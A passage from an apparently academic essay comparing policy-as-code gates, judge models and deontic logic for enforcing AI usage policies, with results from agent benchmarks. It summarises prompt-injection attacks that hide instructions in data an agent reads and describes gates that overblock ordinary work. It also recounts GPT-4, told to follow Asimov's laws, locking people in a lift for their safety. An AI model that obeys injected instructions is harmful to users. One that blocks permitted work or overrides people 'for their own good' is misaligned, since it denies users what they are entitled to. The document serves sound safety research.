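permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"showDose", resource)
unless { principal.isVerifiedClinician };
```

The first rule permits everything, so that the assistant can do its other work. The second is R1 with R4 as its exception. If the company wrote R4 as a separate `permit`, the `forbid` would override it, so the exception has to go inside the rule, as in Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks.

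The company could also replace both rules with a `permit` for clinicians, since Cedar denies whatever no rule permits. Decisions about doses would be the same, but R1 would no longer appear in the file. If someone later added a rule permitting all actions by paying customers, every paying customer could get a dose, which an explicit `forbid` would prevent.

R2 doesn't fit this arrangement. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which covers the use of Cedar for AI agents, explains that a rule can refer to a tool's parameters through the context. But the parameters of `showDose` might be the name of a medicine and the patient's age. They don't include the answer that the assistant writes around the dose, so no rule can test that answer for a warning. The company has to treat sending an answer as an action and describe the text in the context:

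```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendAnswer", resource)
when { context.statesDose && !context.hasWarning };
```

R3 has the same form with the two conditions reversed. R1 should also cover `sendAnswer`, because the assistant may have learned doses in training and could state one without calling any tool.

Another program has to set `statesDose` and `hasWarning` before the request reaches Cedar. The company could put the whole answer in the context instead, but Cedar can only compare text with simple wildcard patterns. A search for "mg" would miss "take two tablets" and would match an answer that only explains what "mg" stands for.

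### Closer to a generator than to a set of statements

Cedar's documentation uses "policy" for a single rule and defines it as "a statement that declares which principals are explicitly permitted, or explicitly forbidden", to act. The engine turns only the rule's scope and conditions into an expression that is true or false of the request, so it doesn't treat the whole rule as a statement. The word `permit` or `forbid` is not part of this expression and only determines how the rule counts toward the decision if the expression is true. A Cedar rule therefore works like a pair of a condition and an output in input/output logic.

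Cedar also behaves like a generator in cases where treating rules as axioms causes trouble. When an ordinary user asks for a dose, the request satisfies the condition of R1 and the engine returns Deny. Amazon's solver, given R1 as an axiom, would have treated the case as impossible. If one rule permits a request and another forbids it, both conditions are true, but this does not create a contradiction from which any statement would follow. Even when an SMT solver analyses the rules, its formulas are norm-propositions about which requests the rules allow, and no rule becomes an axiom.

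For an answer that states a dose, out1 returns the obligation to add a warning, while Cedar returns Deny and the identifiers of the rules responsible. A program can combine the obligation with others or use it to plan a better answer. It can't derive from Deny alone that a warning would help, though it could test whether one would by resubmitting the request with `hasWarning` set to true. A Cedar decision also can't trigger another rule, whereas an output in out3 can.

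Cedar also needs more complete facts than out1. If nobody has checked an answer for a dose, out1 can still determine which rules apply. The Cedar version of R2 would fail when reading the missing attribute, and the engine would ignore that policy.

### Cedar rules from a medical policy

Writing Cedar rules by hand takes time, so Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had language models do it. They started from an 88-rule safety policy that Hong and colleagues created for MedAgentBench, a test in which agents work with electronic medical records. One model drafted the Cedar rules. Cedar's tools checked the draft for syntax errors, conflicts and rules with no effect, and another model judged whether it matched the meaning of the policy. Mondl and colleagues also added rules based on checks that were in Hong and colleagues' software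 but not in the written policy.

Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded conversations and counted how many their Cedar rules would have blocked. Hong and colleagues had written safeguards by hand for 23 of the 88 rules and found no violations in 300 ordinary tasks with those safeguards switched on. The Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of those conversations (55.7%). Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to the Cedar rules' broader coverage of the policy.

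This is probably part of the explanation, but the block rate counts every conversation in which some rule fired, whether or not the agent had done anything wrong. One of the added rules, which fired 280 times, requires every service request to have the priority "stat", meaning immediate, although the written policy tells the agent to use that priority only when the user has asked for it. Across three sets of ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 conversations in which the agent tried to write to a record. Where prompts tried to manipulate the agent into violations, they blocked all 99. A single rule forbidding every write would have scored even higher, and Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how much useful work the agent could still do.

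The overall rate also depends on the mix of tasks, and many MedAgentBench tasks only ask the agent to look something up. Cedar can deny tool calls but not dialogue, so it can't block a conversation that has no tool calls. It can block one without a write attempt, although Mondl and colleagues say it can't, because some rules restrict reading too, for example by forbidding queries for more than 50 records. In their totals for another set of 300 ordinary conversations, the rules blocked 173, of which only 79 included a write. In one adversarial set, seven of the 49 conversations went unblocked. The agent refused without calling a tool in five of them and only retrieved data in the other two.

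### A gate for customer service

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests a gate that can block a working agent's tool calls. A language model translates the written policy into rules once, and a program repairs or discards faulty rules before the gate uses them. Each rule blocks certain tools while a condition holds or until it holds. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get a cancellation through by claiming that the customer agreed to it. When the gate blocks a call, it returns an error that names the rule, and the agent can try something else.

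Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, where simulated customers ask an agent to change flights or retail orders under a written company policy. The agent ran on the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, a small open model. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because checking with the gate's own rules would reveal few violations in calls the gate had allowed.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
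|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations among state-changing calls | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Task attempts passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Passed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In the airline tasks, the gate blocked 226 state-changing calls, which are calls that alter a booking, an order or a customer's details. The agent completed only a third as many of these calls as it did without the gate, but it passed more tasks. A forbidden change usually leaves the booking database in a state that fails the task, so blocking the change lets the agent try again. The improvement on single attempts could be due to chance, but the improvement in passing the same task two, three or four times was statistically significant. The small drop in retail was not statistically significant.

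The violation rates without the gate depend on how one reads the policy. The agent's most common failure was to make a change without the customer's explicit confirmation, and Yu and colleagues require a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the gate still lowers them to 2.6% and 5.3%. A stronger agent would probably commit fewer violations without the gate and so gain less from it.

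Yu and colleagues also built a verifier in which a language model reads the conversation before each state-changing call. Its effect on success in the airline tasks was not significantly different from the gate's, but the average run took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. The verifier made 347 model calls over 250 runs, while the gate made none and took about three microseconds per decision. With a local model as the verifier, the agent passed all five attempts at 16% of the tasks, compared with 32% with the gate.

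A gate can also block much of the work a company wants done. Yu and colleagues ran their gate on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. For tasks in the messaging app Slack, they used rules that mostly allowed the agent to act only on channels, people and links the user had named. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Ordinary Slack tasks often involve a link or channel that the agent finds by reading messages, and the rules couldn't distinguish these from an attacker's.

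### Rules about order and history

Cedar decides each request without any record of earlier ones, so a rule such as "confirm before writing" needs another program to keep track of the conversation. In Mondl and colleagues' system, that program sets a flag, `pending_write_confirmed`, once the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it, and the Cedar rules only read the flag. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) similarly reduces the history to a fixed set of records. A language model fills in some of the records that depend on the meaning of a text.

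Two of Mondl and colleagues' rules use the flag `pending_write_confirmed`, but small differences in wording make them treat a missing flag differently. One forbids a write if the flag is present and false, so a missing flag allows the write. The other forbids a write unless the flag is present and true, so a missing flag blocks it.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the policy engine itself a memory. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and runs the same upload command again. The engine should allow the first upload and deny the second, but a checker given only the command can't distinguish them. Tether labels each file, for example as public or sensitive. When the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report gets the inventory's label, so the rule against uploading sensitive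 files blocks the second upload.

To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable layer over the file system and records its requests to the operating system. It holds back network traffic until it has checked the rules, and keeps file changes only if the rules allow them. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing a leak. On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope, and its false-positive rates on harmless runs were 2.3% and 5.0%. The scope excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule and are harmful only because of what the agent's work means. It also excludes runs that depend on systems Tether can't trace, such as databases.

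### Duties to act and rules about speech

Even a gate with a memory can't make an agent act, so it can't enforce the GDPR's deadline for answering requests. It can enforce "get confirmation before cancelling a booking" by blocking the cancellation until the customer confirms. But if the medicines policy also required the assistant to tell anyone who reports an overdose to call an ambulance, the gate couldn't make a silent assistant give that advice, because there would be no message to block.

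One rule in the medical policy requires the agent to stop after a tool error, report the failure and propose safe next steps. Mondl and colleagues' Cedar translation forbids further tool calls while the last one counts as failed. This enforces the stopping but loses the other two duties, so an agent that never reports the failure still complies fully. The rules that Zhang and colleagues call "procedural obligations" are conditions that the agent must meet before it may act, and none of them requires it to act.

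A gate can enforce R2, even though it sounds like a duty to act, because R2 applies only when the assistant is about to send an answer that includes a dose. The gate holds back the answer until the assistant adds a warning. The company could also write software that adds the warning automatically. The overdose rule would need a program that detects a report of an overdose and then displays the advice or alerts a person. That program would carry out the duty itself, which is more than allowing or blocking what the agent proposes.

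Rules about what an agent may say are a separate difficulty. Yu and colleagues excluded them because their gate governs only tool calls. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, an attack that tried to make the agent recommend a particular place to the user sometimes succeeded, because the agent needed no tool to make the recommendation. Mondl and colleagues left out whole sections of the medical policy, including those on how the agent presents itself and describes its clinical reasoning, because no Cedar condition could test them.

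R1, R2 and R3 are about what the assistant tells users, so a gate for them is only as reliable as the program that sets `statesDose` and `hasWarning`. If that program fails to detect a dose, Cedar will correctly apply the rules to a false description of the answer and let the answer through.

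## Policies as text that a model interprets

A Cedar gate can use a language model to detect whether an answer states a dose. A model that recognises a dose in "take two tablets" can also interpret R1. A company can therefore leave its policy in English and give it to a judge model, a language model that reads a written policy and an output and judges whether the output complies.

The main argument for having a model interpret a policy as text is that people write usage policies for readers who will interpret them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, count about 3,000 words in the content policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's. They divide such policies into what to look for, why it matters and how to apply the rules in detail. A formal version usually leaves out why it matters. Suppose a user asks what the warning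 on a packet of painkillers means, and the assistant quotes and explains it without stating a dose. A gate would block the answer under R3 because it contains a dosing warning and no dose. But R3 is there to keep people from learning to skip warnings, and this user asked about one. A judge model whose instructions include the reason for R3 could let the answer through.

Formalising a policy can also mean leaving out rules that don't fit the formal language, as Mondl and colleagues did with the sections on how a medical agent presents itself. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can apply an organisation's rules in the form its staff already use, without translating them into logic or code. They concede that a model can answer the same question about the same rules differently from one run to the next.

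### How a judge model works

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a judge model that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it takes a policy and some content and returns a classification with its reasoning. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one way to connect it to an application. The policy goes in the system message, which gives the model its instructions before the content. An added line tells the model to end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. For the medicines policy, the company would supply R1 to R4 and the assistant's answer. It would also supply whether the user is a verified clinician, because the model can't learn that from the answer.

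Older safety classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a policy, but never receive the policy itself. Engineers have to retrain them when the policy changes, whereas with a judge model they only have to edit the text. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

At run time, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and an internal judge model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Auditors run judge models over collected answers, and developers use them in training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how this training works in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A model criticises answers in light of a written principle, and the assistant learns from the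 revised answers. Later, a model chooses the better of two answers under a principle picked at random, and the assistant learns from those choices too. Inconsistent verdicts can therefore change how the assistant behaves. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the related point that conflicting or underspecified principles leave a lot of discretion to whoever ranks the answers.

Several groups have since built other safeguard models that read a policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a model with a fixed list of categories that a written policy can adjust. The model in *OmniGuard* (2025) returns a label, the categories violated and a written critique. *LPG* (2026) uses a numbered list of rules and returns either "safe" or the numbers of the violated rules, so an auditor could distinguish a breach of R1 alone from a breach of R1 and R2. *SingGuard* (2026) trains its model on examples in which the same content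 gets different labels under different rules. This should teach the model to apply the policy it receives instead of a fixed definition of harm.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the labels for all of them were right. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger version, 32.5% for the general model it came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on a single policy was probably much higher, because one wrong label made the whole result wrong. But the policies and correct labels were OpenAI's own, so the test provides little evidence about how well the model would apply another company's policy.

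### A test on Bluesky's policy

Majumdar and colleagues tested a range of models on 4,000 Bluesky posts that team members had labelled by hand. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' detailed rules, so the team used those of Hive, a service that automates some of Bluesky's labels. The results below are for 1,000 random posts, with the full policy in each model's instructions. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe posts that were flagged, and F1 combines the two.

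| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so these scores depend on about two dozen posts. Gemini 3.5 found two-thirds of the unsafe posts, with about four false alarms for every five correct flags. On a separate set of posts that Bluesky had already flagged, the first three models in the table all scored about 0.92, only slightly above the 0.91 that flagging every post would have scored.

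The last two models in the table, Llama Guard and Shieldstral, are specialised safety models. Shieldstral's developers designed it to take different policies at run time, yet it flagged a third of the random posts. The general-purpose models that both safety models were built from did better with the same policy, scoring 0.44 and 0.35. Training a model to detect unsafe content evidently doesn't guarantee that it can apply a new policy.

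Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen3.5, usually gave a post the same label. Majumdar and colleagues also asked both models to cite the rules behind their labels. The models cited similar rules when they agreed and rather different ones when they disagreed. When Gemma 4 labelled a post "rude" and Qwen3.5 labelled it safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions. Two members of the team then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement with each other was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of these posts may therefore have no clearly right label under the policy, even for a better model.

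### Audits against developers' own specifications

Some AI developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, and researchers use judge models to check whether the models comply. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the modest requirement that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification when another copy of that model is the judge. The researchers generated 20 test prompts for each of 118 statements and tested 16 models. By this measure, Anthropic's models complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

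Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad answers, so these figures aren't failure rates for ordinary use. The figure for Google is also hard to interpret, because Google's "specification" was a set of rules from 2022 for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow.

A verdict can depend heavily on a rule's wording. Under one of OpenAI's rules, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also avoid advice that could cause immediate injury if it is improper, and give a disclaimer and generic advice instead. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judge models marked their answers as violations. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the letter of the rule over its spirit. This weakens the argument that a judge model preserves a policy's purpose, although the judges may have read the text correctly and the rule may be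 badly drafted.

A model can also apply a rule too broadly. He and colleagues had GPT-4 operate an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. They told the model that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how often models agree when they judge answers against a policy. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's specification and had each assess 5,000 answers. Claude flagged 48% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35% and Gemini 37%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale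 like the one above. The test scenarios forced a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice, so the judges would probably agree more often on routine answers.

In one scenario, a parent asks for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant provides one. The judge o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, but Claude rated it a violation because leaving out well-established theories conflicts with the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. In another, the assistant explained how banks assess loans. Claude approved the answer, while o3 faulted it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Each judge was stricter in one of the two cases, so a company couldn't correct for their disagreement by assuming that one is always stricter.

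Zhang and colleagues use these disagreements to find faults in the specification. In scenarios where five OpenAI models gave very different answers to the same request, all five failed to comply 5.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% for scenarios chosen at random. One would expect such varied answers to include at least one that complied, so the higher rate suggests that some of the rules left no clearly acceptable answer.

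### What happens when the wording changes

Majumdar and colleagues compared versions of the Bluesky policy with different amounts of detail. Adding detailed rules to the bare category descriptions roughly halved the number of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, but 95–96% of a model's labels stayed the same across the versions. Unsafe posts are rare, so changing a few labels can remove half of the flags.

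He and colleagues kept the rules fixed and changed the instructions for interpreting them. They took 56 principles from Claude's constitution, rewrote them as duties, and asked five open models whether real chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, in more than 85%. This may be partly because nobody had specified when the rules apply. One of the two requires an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and models could easily disagree about whether a soup recipe breaks it.

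For the five most disputed rules, the researchers added one of 12 instructions adapted from the principles that courts use to interpret statutes. One had the judge read the rule narrowly, and another had it read the rule broadly. Without such an instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about wanting solely "humanity's benefit".

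He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until different ways of interpreting them led to more similar verdicts, and this improved consistency too. But five judges can agree because they all misread a rule in the same way, so a company that used this method for R1 would still have to check that the new wording forbids what the company wanted to forbid.

### An older benchmark of reasoning about obligations

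A judge model sometimes has to work out what follows from a rule. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on five models, of which GPT-4o did best overall. They gave each model a premise and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. GPT-4o's accuracy on three patterns was:

| Inference | Correct answer | Question only | With worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
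|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory, so permitted | Follows | 57% | 82% | 78% |
| Not permitted, so not obligatory | Follows | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Obligatory to do A, so obligatory to do A or B | Doesn't follow | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The first two inferences are equivalent in classical logic, yet without examples GPT-4o always accepted the second and often rejected the first. The wording was part of the reason. The benchmark uses "you can choose to" to express permission, and GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". Many people would agree, because "can choose to" suggests that one may also choose not to. But the benchmark used four other phrases for permission, so this wording probably explains only some of the errors.

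The third pattern is Ross's letter. The inference is valid in KD, but Ozeki and colleagues counted accepting it as an error because most people find it wrong. GPT-4o accepted, for example, that someone who must pay their taxes must pay them or evade them. So Ross's problem can still arise when a policy is left in English. Worked examples removed the error, but one of them was Ross's letter, so GPT-4o may have copied the pattern.

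GPT-4o also did worse when a premise or conclusion contradicted common sense. When given no examples, its accuracy fell from 94% on statements that fit common sense to 72% on those that didn't. This matters for usage policies, which often contain rules that look odd to someone who doesn't know the reason for them.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, so none of these figures describes current models. Some research in 2026 studies unwritten norms instead. For *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues asked models which object a person means by, say, "the mug" when the answer depends on a norm such as serving drinks in clean mugs. Even the strongest models tested were inconsistent, but people often disagreed about these cases too. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), models mostly failed to learn a group's hidden rule from being shut out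 of its discussions. A judge model has an easier task because it is given the rule in writing.

### Verdicts that fit no single reading

A judge model's verdict, such as "this answer breaks R1", is a compliance statement, so it is true or false. The rule remains a sentence in the model's instructions, and nobody has to write it as an axiom, a breach flag or a pair. The company can use the verdicts without taking a position on Jørgensen's dilemma.

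The drawback is that nothing makes the model's verdicts consistent with one another. A formal checker applies each rule the same way in every case. If an engineer has mistranslated R1, the verdicts are wrong, but they all follow from one reading that somebody can inspect and correct. A judge model, by contrast, might decide that "Adults usually take two tablets" states an individual dose, and later decide that "At your weight, take two tablets" doesn't. Either verdict might be defensible alone, but no sensible reading of R1 supports both. GPT-4o's answers about obligation and permission are inconsistent in the same way, since no classical logic accepts one of those two inferences and rejects the other.

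Engineers can make a model's output more repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, as both Majumdar et al. and Ozeki et al. did. The model is then more likely to give the same verdict when it judges the same answer twice, but its verdicts on different answers may still be inconsistent with each other.

One reply is that human courts have the same problem. Judges don't work from a formal version of a statute, and two of them may read it differently. He et al. point out that legal systems limit this inconsistency through precedent, appeals and shared principles of interpretation, while AI training has no comparable safeguards. I think the comparison with courts is a good reply to anyone who considers judge models unusable, but a company would have to build the safeguards.

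A company can try to imitate precedent by putting earlier decisions in the model's instructions. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with Bluesky's past decisions and compared the method with common law. With ten typical examples of each kind of violation, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, almost the same as with the written policy. When they instead chose the past violations most similar to each new post, which is closer to how a lawyer looks for precedents, models flagged far too many posts. This may be because the similar examples were all posts that Bluesky had flagged, while the safe examples came from the accounts of news media, universities and other organisations. A court's precedents also include close cases that the defendant won, and they come with reasons.

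Appeals are harder to imitate, partly because an appeal should establish which reading of the rule is right. Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges, which settles a case without establishing that. An appeal also needs a reliable account of why the first judge decided as it did. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that judge models can agree closely on verdicts while their justifications are unstable, which may mislead people who review the records. The safeguard in *RealGuard* (2026) reasons without producing text and uses a separate component to write an explanation on request. A reviewer would need evidence that this explanation matches the reasoning behind the verdict.

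A company could instead send disputed verdicts to people with the authority to decide what the rule means. If they decided that R1 covers typical adult doses, they could add that to the policy, and the judge model would have it for the next case.

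## What each approach does when a rule is broken or two rules conflict

Even if everyone agrees on what R1 covers, a checker has to deal with answers that break it. Suppose the assistant has told an ordinary user to take two tablets. Most people would readily conclude from the policy that the assistant should have stated no dose, but that since it did, the answer needs a warning. Logicians have found it surprisingly hard to build a formal system that gives this result.

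### Chisholm's paradox

In standard deontic logic, or KD, one natural translation of the case is:

- R1: O(not-*d*)
- R2: if *d*, then O*w*
- R3: O(if not-*d*, then not-*w*)
- Fact: *d*

R2 and the fact give O*w*. R1 and R3 give O(not-*w*), by axiom K. But by axiom D, O*w* implies that a warning is permitted, so O(not-*w*) is false. The four lines therefore contradict each other. A checker built on this translation would work until the assistant stated a dose, and from then on it could prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

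The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published this puzzle in 1963. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The English sentences seem consistent, so most logicians attribute the puzzle to the translation into formal logic or to the logic itself.

R2 and R3 look alike in English but have different forms in the translation. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction but causes other problems, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an example about a broken promise.

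If R2 becomes O(if *d*, then *w*), which has the same form as R3, it already follows from R1. No ideal world contains a dose, so "if there is a dose, there is a warning" is true in all of them, as is "if there is a dose, there is no warning". R2 therefore adds nothing, and the program can't derive a duty to warn. It can still derive O(not-*w*) from R1 and R3, so its only output about the two tablets is to leave out the warning.

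Suppose instead that R3 becomes "if not-*d*, then O(not-*w*)", like R2. Once there is a dose, the rule is true because its condition is false, so it adds nothing. The program derives O(not-*d*) and O*w*. Both look right, but KD combines them into O(not-*d* and *w*). The ideal answer would then include a dosing warning but no dose, which R3 is meant to prevent. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. In the promise example, it means you ought to both keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it.

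Dropping axiom D makes the original translation consistent, but a warning is still both obligatory and forbidden, and it follows that everything else is too.

Some logicians have tried to separate the duties in time, so that one holds before the breach and the other after it. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that this fails for some versions of the paradox, including the one about dogs and warning signs. Separating the duties in time wouldn't help with the medicines policy either, because the dose and the warning belong in the same answer.

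Breach flags avoid the paradox because the program never derives an obligation from them. If the answer about the two tablets has no warning, it raises the flags for R1 and R2, and adding a warning lowers one. A program that treats the dose as fixed can therefore find the best remaining option by counting flags. This works for R1 to R3, but a company whose rules differ in importance would have to weight the flags differently.

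### Keeping the rules that fit the facts

For an answer that states a dose, simple-minded output (out1) consists of not-*d*, *w* and their consequences, while reusable output (out3) contains every formula. To get usable advice after a breach, Makinson and van der Torre remove just enough rules to make the output consistent with the facts. The method has three steps:

1. Find the sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts.
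2. Keep only the largest ones, meaning those to which no further rule can be added without losing consistency. These sets form the *maxfamily*.
3. Compute the output of each remaining set. These outputs form the *outfamily*.

If the answer includes a dose, any set that includes R1 outputs not-*d*, which contradicts the facts. R2 and R3 can stay together because R3's condition doesn't hold. The maxfamily therefore has one member, the set of R2 and R3, and the outfamily has one member, which consists of *w* and its consequences. The answer needs a warning under both simple-minded and reusable output.

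This result no longer includes R1. Steen, who works through Chisholm's example in the same way, notes that a violated obligation may still be in force but isn't in the constrained output. If an auditor relied on the constrained output, an answer with a dose and a warning would pass, because it meets the only obligation left. The auditor needs the unconstrained output of out1, which includes not-*d*, so that the dose shows up as a breach. An assistant that has already sent the dose needs the constrained output, because it can still send a warning but can't take back the dose. A company can run both calculations on the same three pairs.

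A draft is different because the assistant can still delete the dose. Makinson and van der Torre suggest that whether to cut a rule may depend on whether the fact that violates it is unalterable. Under unconstrained out1, the assistant would have to remove the dose and add a warning. Doing both would leave an answer with a warning and no dose, which breaks R3. It is better to leave the dose out of the input, since nothing about it is settled yet. Reusable output then correctly requires a new draft to have no dose and no warning.

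### Doubts about the method

Makinson and van der Torre had doubts about their own method, mainly because its results depend on how the rules are divided up. They ask whether this dependence on wording is "a virtue, or a vice". In their example, a cottage should have neither a fence nor a dog but, if it has a dog, must have both a fence and a warning sign. The cottage has a dog. If a single rule bans both fences and dogs, the dog contradicts that rule, so the method removes all of it and returns a duty to have a fence and a sign. If separate rules ban fences and dogs, the dog contradicts only the ban on dogs. The ban on fences then conflicts with the rule that requires one, and the method returns two alternatives: no fence, or a fence and a sign.

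The method may also remove too much. Suppose the company had written R1 as "The assistant must neither state an individual dose nor recommend a brand". Once an answer states a dose, the method drops the whole rule, and the constrained output no longer forbids recommending a brand. If the company had written two separate rules, the ban on recommending a brand would remain. A program could first split such rules automatically, but Makinson and van der Torre doubt that this would always be right and say it looks "suspiciously like hacking".

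With reusable output, the method can remove a rule that nobody has broken. Suppose the only known fact is that an answer carries a warning. R1 and R3 together would forbid the warning, so the method must drop one of them. The outfamily then has two members, one with a duty to state no dose and one with no duties. A cautious program that reports only the duties common to both would report none, although R1 is unconditional and may not have been broken. Simple-minded output doesn't have this problem.

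Constrained output is also harder to compute. According to Steen, deciding whether it contains a given obligation is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, while the same problem for unconstrained output is coNP-complete. Computer scientists expect second-level problems to be harder, which could matter for a long policy.

### Later repairs

A company wouldn't need two separate calculations if keeping the broken duty in the output caused no trouble. *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning* (Parent and van der Torre, 2014) describes a system that keeps it there. Its example is a man who ought to attend a meeting and ought to send a note if and only if he will be absent. Even if he intends to stay at home, he can conclude that he ought to change his mind, attend and send no note. But this system can combine a broken duty with the duty that the breach triggers, so for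 the medicines policy it still derives "no dose and a warning".

The later system in Parent and van der Torre's *I/O Logics with a Consistency Check* prevents this. A program may combine two obligations only if they are consistent with each other and with the condition under which they hold. Given a dose, the program derives "no dose" from R1 and "a warning" from R2, but it can't combine them because "no dose" contradicts the condition. It also derives "no dose and no warning" as a single obligation, which is what the assistant should have done. An auditor can identify the breach from these obligations, and the assistant can look for those it can still meet.

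This system also has derivation rules, so a program can show how it reached an obligation. Nobody has found such rules for constrained output. The drawback of this system is again the loss of WO, the rule for weakening outputs.

Other repairs keep possible worlds but rank them from better to worse. "A warning is obligatory given a dose" then means that the best worlds with a dose all have a warning. Suppose the company ranks answers with neither a dose nor a warning first, answers with both second, and all others last. Then R1 to R3 are all true, and stating a dose causes no contradiction.

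Exceptions are harder for these logics. Suppose the company replaced R4 with a rule that the assistant *must* tell verified clinicians the doses they ask for. Under R1, the assistant gives no dose in the best worlds, but under the new rule it does give one in the best worlds where a clinician asks. So no clinician asks in any of the best worlds overall, and it follows that clinicians ought not to ask. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this "the fallacy of the prohibited exception". In his example, a rule against eating with your fingers has an exception for asparagus, and it follows that nobody ought to serve you asparagus.

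One earlier repair avoids the fallacy only by losing the general rule. Parent objects that a compliance checker needs the rule to determine whether someone has broken it. His solution uses two rankings, one for how good a world is and one for how normal, so a situation can be unusual without being bad.

Parent also adopts a test for telling exceptions from contrary-to-duty rules. A more specific rule can override a general one only if its condition can hold while everyone obeys the general rule. A clinician can ask for a dose without the assistant stating one, so the new rule for clinicians can be an exception to R1. A rule about answers that state a dose can't be an exception, because every such answer breaks R1. The test would matter if someone rewrote R2 as "An answer that states a dose must state it with a warning". This version conflicts with R1 because it requires a dose, and it is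 also more specific. Without the test, it would override R1 for every answer that broke R1.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones have been developing a different kind of logic since 1997. It distinguishes what ought ideally to be so from what actually ought to be so, given what is already settled. Once the assistant has stated a dose, ideally there ought to be no dose and no warning, but actually there ought to be a warning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" seems to mean the same thing in both cases, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action.

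Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a more technical problem. Deontic explosion is the derivation of far too many obligations, in the worst case all of them, from a breach or a conflict. Carmo and Jones's latest system, from 2022, allows a limited form of it. Suppose a student can get an A, B, C or D:

1. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C.
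2. In both cases, then, it ought to be "A or C". By the system's rules, the same holds when the grade could be any of the four.
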